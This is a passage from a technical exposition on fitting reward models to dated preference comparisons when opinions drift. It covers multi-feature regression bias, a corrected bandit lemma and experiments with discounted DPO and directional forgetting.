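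A developer who keeps only running totals and discards the dated votes can't later switch to a different discount factor, compute what a window would have given, or remove one person's votes from the estimate.

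## Rewards with many features

The formulas for lag and window length treat each reward gap as one number estimated from its own comparisons. A reward model scores every response using the same features, so comparing one pair also changes the estimated gaps of other pairs. As a result, the estimate can match the rewards from different dates for different features, and sometimes it doesn't match the rewards from any date.

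### The fit as a matrix-weighted average

Suppose each response has $d$ features, such as its length or whether it contains a caveat, and its reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a coefficient. If $\theta_t$ is the vector of true coefficients at time $t$, and $x_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $i$, the reward gap is $x_i^\top\theta_t$. For a language model, Son and colleagues use the last hidden layer's activations as the features.

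Under the straight-line approximation, comparison $i$ gives a noisy reading $d_i$ of its gap, and the weighted fit is a weighted least-squares regression:

$$\hat\theta \approx V^{-1}\sum_i w_i\,x_i d_i, \qquad V = \sum_i w_i\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

Replacing each reading with its average value, $x_i^\top\theta_{t_i}$, gives

$$E[\hat\theta] \approx \sum_i A_i\,\theta_{t_i}, \qquad A_i = V^{-1} w_i\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

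The matrices $A_i$ add up to the identity matrix, just as ordinary averaging weights add up to 1, so the fit is a weighted average of past coefficients with matrices as the weights. Cheung and colleagues write the sliding-window estimate in this form, with a penalty term added to $V$.

A comparison gives information only about the features on which its two responses differ. If every comparison varies a single feature, the matrices are diagonal and each coefficient is an ordinary weighted average with its own mean age. Suppose a developer pools a year of data in which annotators compared caveats in the first half and length in the second. The caveat coefficient reflects opinion from about nine months ago, and the length coefficient from about three months ago. The reward of a long response with a caveat combines opinions from both periods.

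If the mix of feature differences is the same at every step, each step's matrices add up to a multiple of the identity. All coefficients then have the same mean age, and the earlier formulas apply to each of them.

### How a change in one feature leaks into another

The matrices cause more trouble when comparisons vary several features together and the combination changes over time. Let the first feature be 1 if a response contains a caveat and 0 if not, and let the second be the response's length in hundreds of words. At first people care about neither, so the true coefficients are (0, 0). Later they like caveats but still don't care about length, so the coefficients become (1, 0).

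The developer has one early and one late comparison, each judged by so many people that the gap is known exactly. In the early one, the responses are equally long and only A has a caveat, so the feature difference is (1, 0) and the gap is 0. In the late one, A has a caveat and is also 100 words longer. The difference is (1, 1) and the gap is 1, so 73% of people prefer A. The fitted coefficients must satisfy

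$$\theta_1 = 0, \qquad \theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1,$$

and the only solution is (0, 1). The fit gives all the credit to length, which never mattered, and none to caveats.

The matrix weights show how this happens:

$$A_{\text{early}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{late}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top rows show that the caveat coefficient comes entirely from the early date. The bottom rows show that the length coefficient is the sum of both late coefficients minus the early caveat coefficient, so the whole change in opinion about caveats is added to the length coefficient. An average with positive weights stays between the lowest and highest past values, but this estimate can fall outside that range because $A_{\text{early}}$ has a negative entry.

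The error grows when the late responses differ less in length. If A is only ten words longer, the late difference is (1, 0.1), the second equation becomes $\theta_1 + 0.1\,\theta_2 = 1$, and the fit is (0, 10). This reward predicts that 99.995% of people would prefer a response that is 100 words longer, although they don't care about length. A language model trained on it would learn to write long answers. The true coefficient of length was 0 at every past date, so the estimate isn't accurate for any older date either.

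Giving the early comparison less weight doesn't help here, because two equations with two unknowns have the same solution whatever the weights. Only a window that excludes the early comparison changes the fit, and the late comparison alone can't separate the two features. A penalty on large coefficients makes the fit depend on the weights. With the late difference (1, 1), a weight of 1 on the late comparison and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the results are:

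| Weight on the early comparison | Caveat coefficient | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The estimate moves towards an even split but never reaches (1, 0). More data of the same kind gives a similar result. Suppose half the early comparisons vary only caveats, half vary only length, and an equal number of late comparisons vary both together. Pooling gives 0.4 for each coefficient, and discounting the early data moves both towards 0.5. The early comparisons are out of date, but they are the only ones that vary the features separately.

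The same thing can happen when every response has its own reward, as on a leaderboard. Suppose people compare A with B early on, when all rewards are equal, and B with C later, when B's reward has risen by 1. The fit gives A and B equal rewards and makes B's reward 1 higher than C's. A's fitted reward is therefore also 1 higher than C's, although their true rewards were equal at both dates.

### The variation budget

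The variation budget $B$ from the earlier bandit result limits the total distance that the coefficients travel over a record of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert \le B,$$

where the double bars denote the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a vector. In the caveat example the coefficients travel a distance of 1. A single gap that drifts by 0.002 a day for a year travels 0.73. The budget counts movement in every direction, so a gap that rises by 0.5 and falls back uses up 1.0. If the yearly change of 0.73 comes from random daily steps instead, the gap typically travels about 11.

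The budget allows slow drift, sudden jumps or any mixture of the two. Guarantees based on it are therefore general, but they must hold even for the worst path it allows.

### How the guarantee changes

For a single gap, the bias of a windowed estimate is at most the total amount the gap moved within the window, which is about $vW$ if the gap moves $v = B/T$ per step on average. Balancing this bias against noise of order $1/\sqrt W$ gives the window length of order $(T/B)^{2/3}$ found earlier.

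With several features, the bias at the current date is

$$V^{-1}\sum_s x_s x_s^\top(\theta_s - \theta_{\text{now}}).$$

Each difference $\theta_s - \theta_{\text{now}}$ is a sum of single steps of the coefficients, and each step is multiplied by the matrix $V^{-1}\sum x_s x_s^\top$, where the sum covers the comparisons made before that step. With one feature, this matrix is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the data from before the step. With several features, it can make the step longer. In the caveat example with a length difference of 0.1, it turns a step of length 1 into an error of length 10.

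Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, limit how much longer a step can become. They bound the bias in any direction $x$ by summing $|x^\top V^{-1}x_s|$ over the window. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to the square root of a product of two terms:

- $W$ times $x^\top V^{-1}x$, which is at most $W/\lambda$ for a direction of length 1, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty;
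- the sum of $x_s^\top V^{-1}x_s$ over the window, which is at most $d$, the number of features.

Each step of the coefficients can therefore add up to $\sqrt{dW/\lambda}$ times its length to the bias. This raises the bound on the bias from order $vW$ to order $vW^{3/2}$, and the window that balances this bias against the noise shrinks to order $(T/B)^{1/2}$. The table leaves out constants, the number of features and logarithmic factors. Its last two rows use the running example of 100 comparisons a day for a year, with time counted in comparisons, $T = 36{,}500$ and $B = 0.73$.

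| | Single gap | General bound with features |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $vW$ | $vW^{3/2}$ |
| Noise | $W^{-1/2}$ | $W^{-1/2}$ |
| Window | $(T/B)^{2/3}$ | $(T/B)^{1/2}$ |
| Error | $(B/T)^{1/3}$ | $(B/T)^{1/4}$ |
| Window in the example | 1,360 comparisons | 220 comparisons |
| Error in the example | 0.027 | 0.067 |

Under the general bound, halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of eight.

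The general bound covers the worst case, in which the window contains almost no information about some direction. If the comparisons in every window vary all the features well, $V$ grows in proportion to $W$ in every direction. Then $x^\top V^{-1}x$ shrinks as $1/W$, the factor of $W$ cancels, and the bias is again of order $vW$. The two-thirds power is therefore still a sensible guide when the features are well mixed. Shortening the window does not fix poor mixing, since a shorter window may contain even less information about the poorly covered direction.

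### An error in the early proofs

Cheung and colleagues claimed the faster rate for linear rewards in general. Their first lemma bounds the bias of a windowed estimate by the distance the coefficients travelled within the window, however many features there are. They used this to derive a window of order $(dT/B)^{2/3}$ and a total regret of order $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the penalty is small enough, the caveat example contradicts the lemma, because the coefficients travel a distance of 1 but the estimate (0, 10) is 10 away from the current coefficients.

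Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, traced the error to the matrix that multiplies each step. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, like those of a certain symmetric matrix, and the proof inferred that it can't lengthen a vector. That inference is valid for symmetric matrices, but this matrix is generally not symmetric. As a simple illustration, Zhao and colleagues give

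$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $Q$ are 1, as for the identity matrix, but $Q$ turns the vector (1, 1) into (−9, 1).

They also proved that any repair of the lemma must include a factor that grows with the window. In their construction, each comparison has two features. The first third of the window has one feature difference and the rest has another, at an angle of less than a degree to the first in a window of 3,000. The largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a step is at least $0.0564\sqrt W$. Computed directly, it is 5.9 for a window of 3,000 and 18.5 for one of 30,000, which matches square-root growth. As with the ten-word difference in length, nearly parallel feature differences are harmful because the fit has to explain a change in opinion by the small difference between them.

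The error spread to several later papers, including the 2019 analysis of discounting by Russac and colleagues and an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' own paper. Touati and Vincent found the same correction independently, though they credit Zhao with noticing the problem first. With the corrected bias, the window, discounting and periodic restarts (discarding all data at fixed intervals) all have a proven regret bound of order $d^{7/8}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds and $B = 1$, leaving out the other factors, this is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 under the original claim.

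Cheung and colleagues' lower bound still holds, so no method can do better than order $T^{2/3}$. The proof that sliding windows come within logarithmic factors of this bound does not hold for linear rewards in general. According to Touati and Vincent, Cheung and colleagues later revised their paper to keep the faster rate only for orthogonal actions, where the features separate as in the diagonal case above.

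Touati and Vincent conclude that forgetting strategies are not optimal for linear bandits. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on regret and doesn't show that regret ever gets that large. Zhao and colleagues write, more cautiously, that they don't know whether the analysis or the algorithm is responsible for the gap. Touati and Vincent report that Wei and Luo reached the faster rate in 2021 with a different method. That method runs copies of an algorithm for unchanging rewards over periods of different lengths, on a randomized schedule, and uses them to detect changes. The result shows that the faster rate is possible, but not whether a plain window or discount can reach it.

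The faulty lemma doesn't affect results for abrupt changes if they are limited to dates when the whole window lies after the last change, as in the 2021 analysis by Russac and colleagues. On those dates, drift causes no bias, whatever the matrix weights.

Zhao and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the worst-case window is too short for ordinary problems. The simulations ran for 50,000 rounds with two features and 20 options. Zhao and colleagues set the window and the restart period to about 1,500 rounds, ten times the length in their theorem. When the true coefficients moved steadily around half a circle, discounting had the lowest regret, followed by the window and restarts. Restarts and the window did better than discounting when the coefficients jumped. The options' features came from the same distribution throughout, so the simulations did not test a shift in the mix of features.

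### A discount rule for preference data

Son and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to language models trained on a fixed record of comparisons. They adapt their proof from work on bandits by Faury and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2023), and separate a learning error, due to limited data, from a tracking error, due to drift. Their theorem sets the discount factor to

$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\frac{B}{dT}\right)^{1/2}.$$

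The memory of the estimate, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is then $(dT/B)^{1/2}$, which has the same power of $T/B$ as the general bound for windows. Ignoring logarithms, the theorem bounds the shortfall in expected reward at step $T$, compared with the best policy for that step, at order $d\,B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For rewards that don't change, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$.

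The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- the developer knows the variation budget $B$;
- every time step before $T$ has at least a minimum number of comparisons and at most a maximum;
- the model that generated the responses varies them in every feature direction (feature coverage);
- the rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, and the features and coefficients are bounded.

The proof also assumes that the prompts and responses don't depend on the date.

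Even with these assumptions, the rate can't hold for every path within the budget. Suppose opinion stays constant until just after the last comparison, then changes by $B$. The data contain no information about the change, so the shortfall stays the same as $n$ grows while the bound shrinks. One step of the proof spreads the drift evenly over all $T$ steps, which is not valid when most of it happens near the end. Bandit guarantees avoid this because they add up regret over all rounds, and a jump affects only the rounds until the estimate has adapted. A developer who fits a reward once can't average the error over rounds in this way.

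Under steady drift, the budget $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound grows as $T^{1/4}$. The bound shrinks with a longer record only if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

The rule is more useful for showing how memory should change than for choosing an exact number. It ignores how many comparisons arrive each day, which affects the best window. In the running example, with one feature, it gives $\gamma \approx 0.955$, which matches a window of 44 days. With 4,000 features and the same budget, it gives the oldest comparison in a year's record 77% of the weight of the newest, which is close to pooling. In Son and colleagues' simulation with eight features, it would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.94.

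If responses don't depend on the date, the mix of feature differences is the same at every step, which removes most of the trouble with matrix weights. The faster rate may well be achievable then, when drift is spread evenly. In practice, feature differences change with each new family of models if developers follow Lambert's advice to collect comparisons on responses from the current family. A developer can measure this change, since the features of old and new responses are both on record. If the matrices $\sum x_i x_i^\top$ for different months are roughly proportional to one another, each coefficient is close to an ordinary weighted average of its past values. Otherwise, a coefficient may reflect a change in opinion about some other feature.

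## Experiments with drifting preferences in language models

The guarantees for rewards with many features assume fixed features and linear rewards, but fine-tuning a language model satisfies neither assumption. Son and colleagues (ICML 2025) therefore also tested discounting in practice. They built preference datasets in which opinions change at a known date, then compared a discounted fit with a pooled one.

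### Discounting in direct preference optimization

RLHF training penalises a language model $\pi$, with strength $\tau$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given reward, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. DPO uses this relation in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

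$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap used in the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

Son and colleagues add a discount to this loss and call the result NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO. With $a_i$ for the age of comparison $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_i \gamma^{a_i}\log\sigma(h_i), \qquad h_i = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)}.$$

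The discount adds no computing cost.

In each training step, a comparison raises the probability of its winner and lowers that of its loser, with a strength proportional to $\gamma^{a_i}\sigma(-h_i)$, where $\sigma(-h_i)$ is the probability that the current fit gives to the losing response. A comparison therefore has more effect when the fit gives its winner a low probability, so the influence of outdated comparisons grows as the model learns current opinion. For a group of similar pairs, the effects balance when the fitted probability equals the weighted share of votes, as for a single question.

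### A simulation with known drift

The first experiment is a simulation without a language model. Each prompt is a list of four random numbers, there are 16 possible responses, and the reward is linear in eight features. The data cover 100 time steps with 20 comparisons each. The true coefficients stay fixed through step 33, rotate by a quarter turn between steps 34 and 66, and then stay fixed again. Son and colleagues tested each fit on 100 pairs at step 101 and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward puts in the currently preferred order.

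If the responses are numbered from 1 to 16, the feature formulas imply that the lower-numbered response in a pair is always better by the end of the record. At the start, the lower-numbered response is better for half of the prompts and the higher-numbered one for the other half. A model that had learned only the old preferences would therefore get about 50% of the test pairs right.

Pooling did worst. Discounting with $\gamma$ at 0.7 or 0.9 and windows of 33 or 50 steps all did much better. Discounting and windowing ended with similar accuracy, but discounting got there in fewer training steps. In further runs, accuracy stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97 and moved towards the pooled result for higher $\gamma$. A 10-step window ended with accuracy close to that of the 33-step window but trained more slowly. Windows long enough to include conflicting preferences did worse.

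The formulas for weight and effective sample size show how different these settings are:

| Setting | Window with the same variance (steps) | Effective comparisons | Weight on the final stable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 100 | 2,000 | 34% |
| Window of 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 68% |
| Window of 33 | 33 | 660 | 100% |
| Window of 10 | 10 | 200 | 100% |
| $\gamma = 0.97$ | 60 | 1,190 | 68% |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 19 | 380 | 97% |
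| $\gamma = 0.7$ | 6 | 113 | 100% |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 3 | 60 | 100% |

The 50-step window did reasonably well even though a third of its data came from the drift period. By step 51 the coefficients had rotated more than halfway, so even the window's oldest comparisons were closer to the final preferences than to the original ones.

Son and colleagues conclude that discounting is less sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$ than a window is to its length. Some of this difference arises because the two settings are on different scales. On a long record, moving $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the matching window from 3 steps to 19, while moving it from 0.97 to 0.99 lengthens it from 66 to 199. Accuracy also responded little to noise. The effective sample size at $\gamma = 0.97$ is 20 times that at $\gamma = 0.5$, yet accuracy was above 80% at both. Their theorem recommends a value of about 0.94,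 which lies within this range, so the simulation doesn't show whether the theorem picks a better value than a rough guess would.

### Three datasets with simulated drift

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model, on three datasets. Each has 100 time steps, with the test set at step 101.

The first dataset uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Son and colleagues generated comparisons from these shares by treating the logarithm of a share as a reward, so an answer chosen by 40% of a country wins two thirds of its comparisons with an answer chosen by 20%. The preferences match opinion in the United States at first, shift gradually over the middle third of the record, and end up matching opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. They kept only answers whose shares differed by at least 0.2 between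 the two countries, sampled 10,000 comparisons for training, and tested on questions that the model had not seen.

The second dataset uses prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but replaces the labels. The reward model PairRM labels the comparisons before a change point at step 51, 66 or 81, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labels the later comparisons and the test set. Son and colleagues also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagree, from 50% to 100%. They used 10,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing.

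The third dataset uses prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing. The labels switch from ArmoRM's score for helpfulness to its score for safety, either at a change point or gradually between steps 33 and 66. These scores can conflict, for example when a prompt asks how to rob a store. (The printed formula for the gradual version runs backwards, so that the labels jump to safety at step 33 and drift back to helpfulness before jumping again. This is presumably a misprint.)

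The main results, with $\gamma = 0.95$ for the first two datasets, were:

- On the survey data, NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy for all three countries, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates.
- On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO stayed above 50% however many labels flipped, while pooled DPO got worse as the share of flipped labels rose. The gap was larger when the change came later.
- On the Helpful and Harmless data, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. Across this dataset and UltraFeedback, the largest gaps after a sudden change were about 20 points, when the change came late and most labels flipped.
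- On a version of UltraFeedback without any change, NS-DPO matched DPO.

Son and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the survey data, writing the time step into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. The model could then in principle learn how preferences depend on the date, but accuracy hardly improved. They don't explain why, but the reason may be that the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between the two responses. Both responses share the same prompt, so the date affects this difference only if the model learns that it changes which kinds of answer people prefer. In a linear reward, a separate feature for the date would cancel out. A language model can learn an interaction between the date and the kind of answer, but it had only about 100 comparisons per step, all about different questions, and the test used a step that never appeared in training.

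### Explaining the results by weight shares

Most of the pattern follows from how much weight each method gives to current preferences. If the change comes at step 51, 66 or 81, the last 50, 35 or 20 steps have labels that reflect current preferences, so pooling puts 50%, 35% or 20% of its weight on them. Discounting puts a share $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma^{100})$ of its weight on the last $k$ steps, which is 92.9%, 83.9% or 64.5% at $\gamma = 0.95$.

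When only some labels flip, the older comparisons on the remaining pairs are still valid. If labels flip on a fraction $\rho$ of pairs and a share $s$ of the weight is on current data, then a share $1-(1-s)\rho$ of the weight is on labels that agree with current preferences. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for pooling and the second is for $\gamma = 0.95$.

| Labels that flip | Change at step 51 | Change at step 66 | Change at step 81 |
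|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75%, 96% | 68%, 92% | 60%, 82% |
| 70% | 65%, 95% | 55%, 89% | 44%, 75% |
| 90% | 55%, 94% | 42%, 85% | 28%, 68% |
| 100% | 50%, 93% | 35%, 84% | 20%, 65% |

With discounting, every cell is above 50%, which fits the finding that NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% throughout. With pooling, the share falls below 50% when the change is late and most labels flip, so the pooled model learns the old preferences. Son and colleagues found the largest gaps under these conditions.

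The NS-DPO paper describes NS-DPO and DPO as performing equally when at most 70% of labels flip. The table suggests this should not hold when the change comes at step 81, because pooling then puts most of its weight on labels that are now wrong. On the Helpful and Harmless data, NS-DPO did outperform DPO at 70%, and its lead grew as the change came later.

By the same arithmetic, $\gamma = 0.95$ would fail if all labels flipped at step 88 or later. It takes 14 steps of new data for current labels to get more than half of the weight, so the discounted fit would still favour the old preferences, though by less than the pooled fit. The UltraFeedback tests don't cover this case, because their latest change point was step 81.

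For the survey data, discounting puts 82% of the weight on the last 33 steps, while pooling puts 33% on them. Discounting nevertheless improved accuracy by only about five to ten points. Predicting how Germans or Brazilians would answer unfamiliar questions is difficult even with up-to-date data.

### How strong the evidence is

These experiments show that a language model's implicit reward responds to discounting roughly as the simple theory predicts. They are weaker evidence of how much a developer would gain by discounting real records.

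The drift in all three datasets is simulated and very large. Replacing one reward model with another can reverse 90% of labels at once, whereas the share of decisive votes on Chatbot Arena for the stronger of two fixed models showed no measurable trend in 2024. In the basketball data, where strength changed over time, recency weighting raised accuracy from 59% to 64%, much less than the 20-point gain in the most extreme simulations. Drift is also simulated in related fields. For example, *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) moves the preferences of simulated control agents towards randomly drawn targets.

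The labels in two of the datasets are also less noisy than human votes, because a reward model always gives the same label to the same pair, whereas people disagree. Discarding data hurts mainly because it leaves fewer labels to average out this noise. The experiments therefore probably understate the harm from discounting.

For the Helpful and Harmless data with a change point at step $t_{cp}$, Son and colleagues set

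$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\ln 100}{100 - t_{cp}}.$$

If the change comes at step 81, this gives $\gamma \approx 0.76$. The rule always leaves less than 1% of the weight on comparisons from before the change, so it works almost like a window that starts at the change. A developer who doesn't know when opinion changed can't use the rule. The UltraFeedback results are more informative because $\gamma$ stayed at 0.95 for all three change points.

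Like regret in the bandit simulations, reward accuracy depends only on which response comes out ahead, so it hides bias in the size of the reward gap. If all labels flip at step 81, discounting gives a fitted probability of about 65% for the response that the new reward model always prefers. Accuracy counts this as fully correct, although the fitted gap is 0.6 and the true gap is far larger. The old data still shrink the reward, and a smaller reward changes the language model's behaviour less.

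Accuracy is also insensitive to variance. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the 10,000 training comparisons have an effective sample size of about 3,850, so the variance is 2.6 times as large as with pooling. If the true gap for some pair is 0.5 and the pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.1, discounting raises the standard error to 0.16. The estimate would still have the wrong sign only about once in a thousand runs, so accuracy would barely change.

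Son and colleagues conclude from the control without drift that a developer can safely apply NS-DPO without knowing whether preferences have drifted. But an accuracy measured on 500 test pairs has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so a loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. With fewer comparisons, noisier labels or a smaller $\gamma$, the loss would be larger. It is safer to conclude that a moderate discount does little harm when the data are plentiful and the goal is only to rank responses correctly.

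Son and colleagues compared discounting with a window only in the small simulation, so the language-model results don't show which is better. They also tested the implicit reward rather than the text that the models write. Before the preference step, they trained the reference model on the preferred responses from all dates, without a discount. The implicit reward measures the change from that reference model, so the influence of outdated responses from that training has little effect on the accuracy score, though it may still affect what the fine-tuned model writes.

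### Forgetting some preferences and keeping others

A window or a discount reduces the weight of all old data at the same rate, even if only some preferences have changed. Someone may switch from wanting short answers to wanting detailed ones and still care just as much about factual accuracy. Down-weighting the old data then loses valid information about accuracy along with outdated information about length.

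In the running example, the best window for a single gap was 27 days. Suppose a reward has many features, comparisons vary them independently, and only one coefficient drifts, at the same rate as that gap. The 27-day window suits that coefficient, but by the variance formulas it makes the estimates of all the others about 3.7 times as noisy as a fit to the whole year would. Ideally, each coefficient would have its own window.

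Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, make this argument for systems that choose which response to show each user. Their system keeps the language models fixed and trains a small neural network to predict how a given user will rate a response. It observes a rating only for the response it shows, so it must sometimes try responses whose ratings it can't predict well. To decide when to do this, it tracks its uncertainty with the matrix

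$$A = \lambda I + \sum_t g_t g_t^\top,$$

where $g_t$ is the vector of features that the network computes for the response it showed at time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the initial uncertainty. This is the same kind of matrix as $V$ in the regression with many features. The uncertainty about a response with features $g$ is $\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1} g}$, and it normally only shrinks as ratings accumulate. If a user's tastes change, the system stays confident in predictions that are now wrong.

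PEARL adds uncertainty back along the direction in which a prediction failed. For each user, it keeps a running average of its prediction errors. When an error exceeds this average, it makes the update

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(\text{error})^2\,g g^\top,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$, and caps the result so that uncertainty never exceeds its initial level. Suppose the matrix holds the equivalent of 100 ratings in some direction, so $A^{-1}$ is 0.01 there. A new rating first lowers it to 0.0099. If the prediction was wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the update then adds 0.0025 and raises it to 0.0124, equivalent to about 81 ratings. One surprising rating therefore cancels about 20 earlier ones in that direction and leaves directions at right angles to it unchanged.

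Discounting the whole matrix would raise uncertainty in every direction. If preferences change in $s$ of $d$ directions and the matrix holds similar amounts of information about each, a uniform discount adds $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty as discounting only the changed directions, for the same increase in those directions. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate this factor at about 25 for 128 features and about five changed directions.

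They tested the system on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After filtering, 5,011 interactions remained, each with four responses whose ratings differed clearly. They trained the network on half of each user's data, then inverted all ratings from a fraction of users, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The table shows the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the remaining data. Greedy selection always picks the response with the highest predicted rating, and the version without added uncertainty sets $\eta = 0$.

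| Users whose ratings flip | PEARL | PEARL without added uncertainty | Greedy | Network never updated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

PEARL's margin over greedy selection grew from 2.0 points to 4.6 as more users flipped. Without drift it was 0.3 points behind, a difference that was not statistically significant. When half of the users flipped, the methods that forget uniformly scored as follows:

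| Method | Average reward | PEARL's margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 200 ratings | 0.544 | 9.7 |
| Window of 500 ratings | 0.547 | 9.4 |
| Window of 1,000 ratings | 0.560 | 8.1 |
| Discounting, factor 0.99 | 0.581 | 6.0 |
| Discounting, factor 0.999 | 0.614 | 2.7 |
| Full reset when errors are high | 0.621 | 2.0 |

The results without drift leave these methods out, so they don't show how much uniform forgetting costs when preferences are stable.

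The margins over windows and discounting are weak evidence about outdated data, because preferences flip after the initial training but before the system collects its first new rating. According to the published algorithm, the uncertainty matrix is also empty at that point, so only the pretrained network is out of date. Every rating collected afterwards reflects current preferences. A window or a discount can only discard or down-weight valid data, so it isn't surprising that both did worse than forgetting nothing. A fairer test would change preferences partway through the new ratings.

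Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy ran such a test, in which 75% of users changed gradually over the first three passes and then stayed the same. After ten passes, PEARL scored 0.641, PEARL without the uncertainty added by directional forgetting scored 0.639, and greedy selection scored 0.605. Almost all of the gain over greedy selection in this test came from exploring more for users whose ratings were hard to predict, and directional forgetting added only 0.002. The test did not include windows or discounting.

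The flips also reverse every preference of some users, whereas in the motivating example one preference of each user changes and the others stay fixed. PEARL's gains take time to appear. After a single pass, which is closer to how a deployed system would be used, PEARL was 1.3 points behind greedy selection when 25% of users flipped, level with it at 50%, and 4.7 points ahead at 75%.

PEARL's update affects which responses the system tries next, but the network that predicts ratings trains on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, regardless of which features have changed. Applying the idea to a reward model would mean lowering the weight of old comparisons for some features and keeping it for others. The developer would also have to identify which features had changed, which is difficult when a change in one coefficient also shifts the estimates of others.

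### Lag when the system chooses its own data

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) studies a system that summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. The system represents a shopper's interests as weights on ten themes, selects review sentences that match them, and has a language model rewrite those sentences as a summary. The shopper scores each summary, and the system raises the weights of its themes if the score is above the shopper's usual level and lowers them if it is below.

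In one simulation, the shopper's interest moved steadily from one theme to another over a fixed period. The system's estimate lagged behind, by an amount that Roy and colleagues plot but don't quantify. They attribute the lag to feedback arriving only after each summary. That would explain a lag of one round, but the way the system updates its weights adds a further delay.

Each score multiplies a theme's weight by a factor, and later updates don't shrink the effect of earlier ones, except through a small minimum weight that stops any theme from disappearing. The updates also get smaller over time, roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so early scores count more than recent ones. If feedback is equally strong in every round, reversing a preference built up over 50 rounds takes about 150 more rounds, compared with 50 under pooling. The estimate can still adapt because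 outdated summaries start to get low scores, and the minimum weight makes the reversal faster.

How the system chose sentences also affected how well it adapted. One version always picked the sentences that best matched its current estimate, and another added some randomness. Both lagged behind the change, but the random version gradually shifted its weight to the new theme, while the other recovered less well. A system that keeps showing summaries about the old theme collects little information about the new one, and discounting can't fix this because it only changes how much the existing data count. A developer who collects comparisons only on the kinds of response that the current reward favours could have the same problem.

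## Choosing a window when the drift rate is unknown

The 27-day window in the running example was best because opinion drifted by exactly 0.002 a day. A real developer has only the dated votes and doesn't know the drift rate. According to Mazzetto and Upfal, methods that need an upper limit on the drift are unusable in practice. A developer can instead test several windows on recent votes, lengthen the window until the estimates disagree, look for dates when opinion changed, or estimate the drift together with the reward.

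### Testing windows on the newest votes

The simplest method is to set aside the newest votes, fit the reward to the earlier ones using each of several windows or discount factors, and see which fit gives the held-out votes the highest probability. The developer then refits to the whole record with that setting. This method assumes that opinion will keep changing much as it did before the test period.

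Developers often hold out a random sample of votes instead, which favours pooling. In the running example, the sample covers the whole year evenly, so about 59% of its votes go to the response that 67% of people now prefer. The pooled fit also predicts 59%, so it scores better on this sample than any window does, however far opinion has moved.

Bong and colleagues used a less misleading test, predicting each match from all the others, both earlier and later. But the errors from steady drift cancel for most matches, so the window width that does best on this test is too wide for the newest date.

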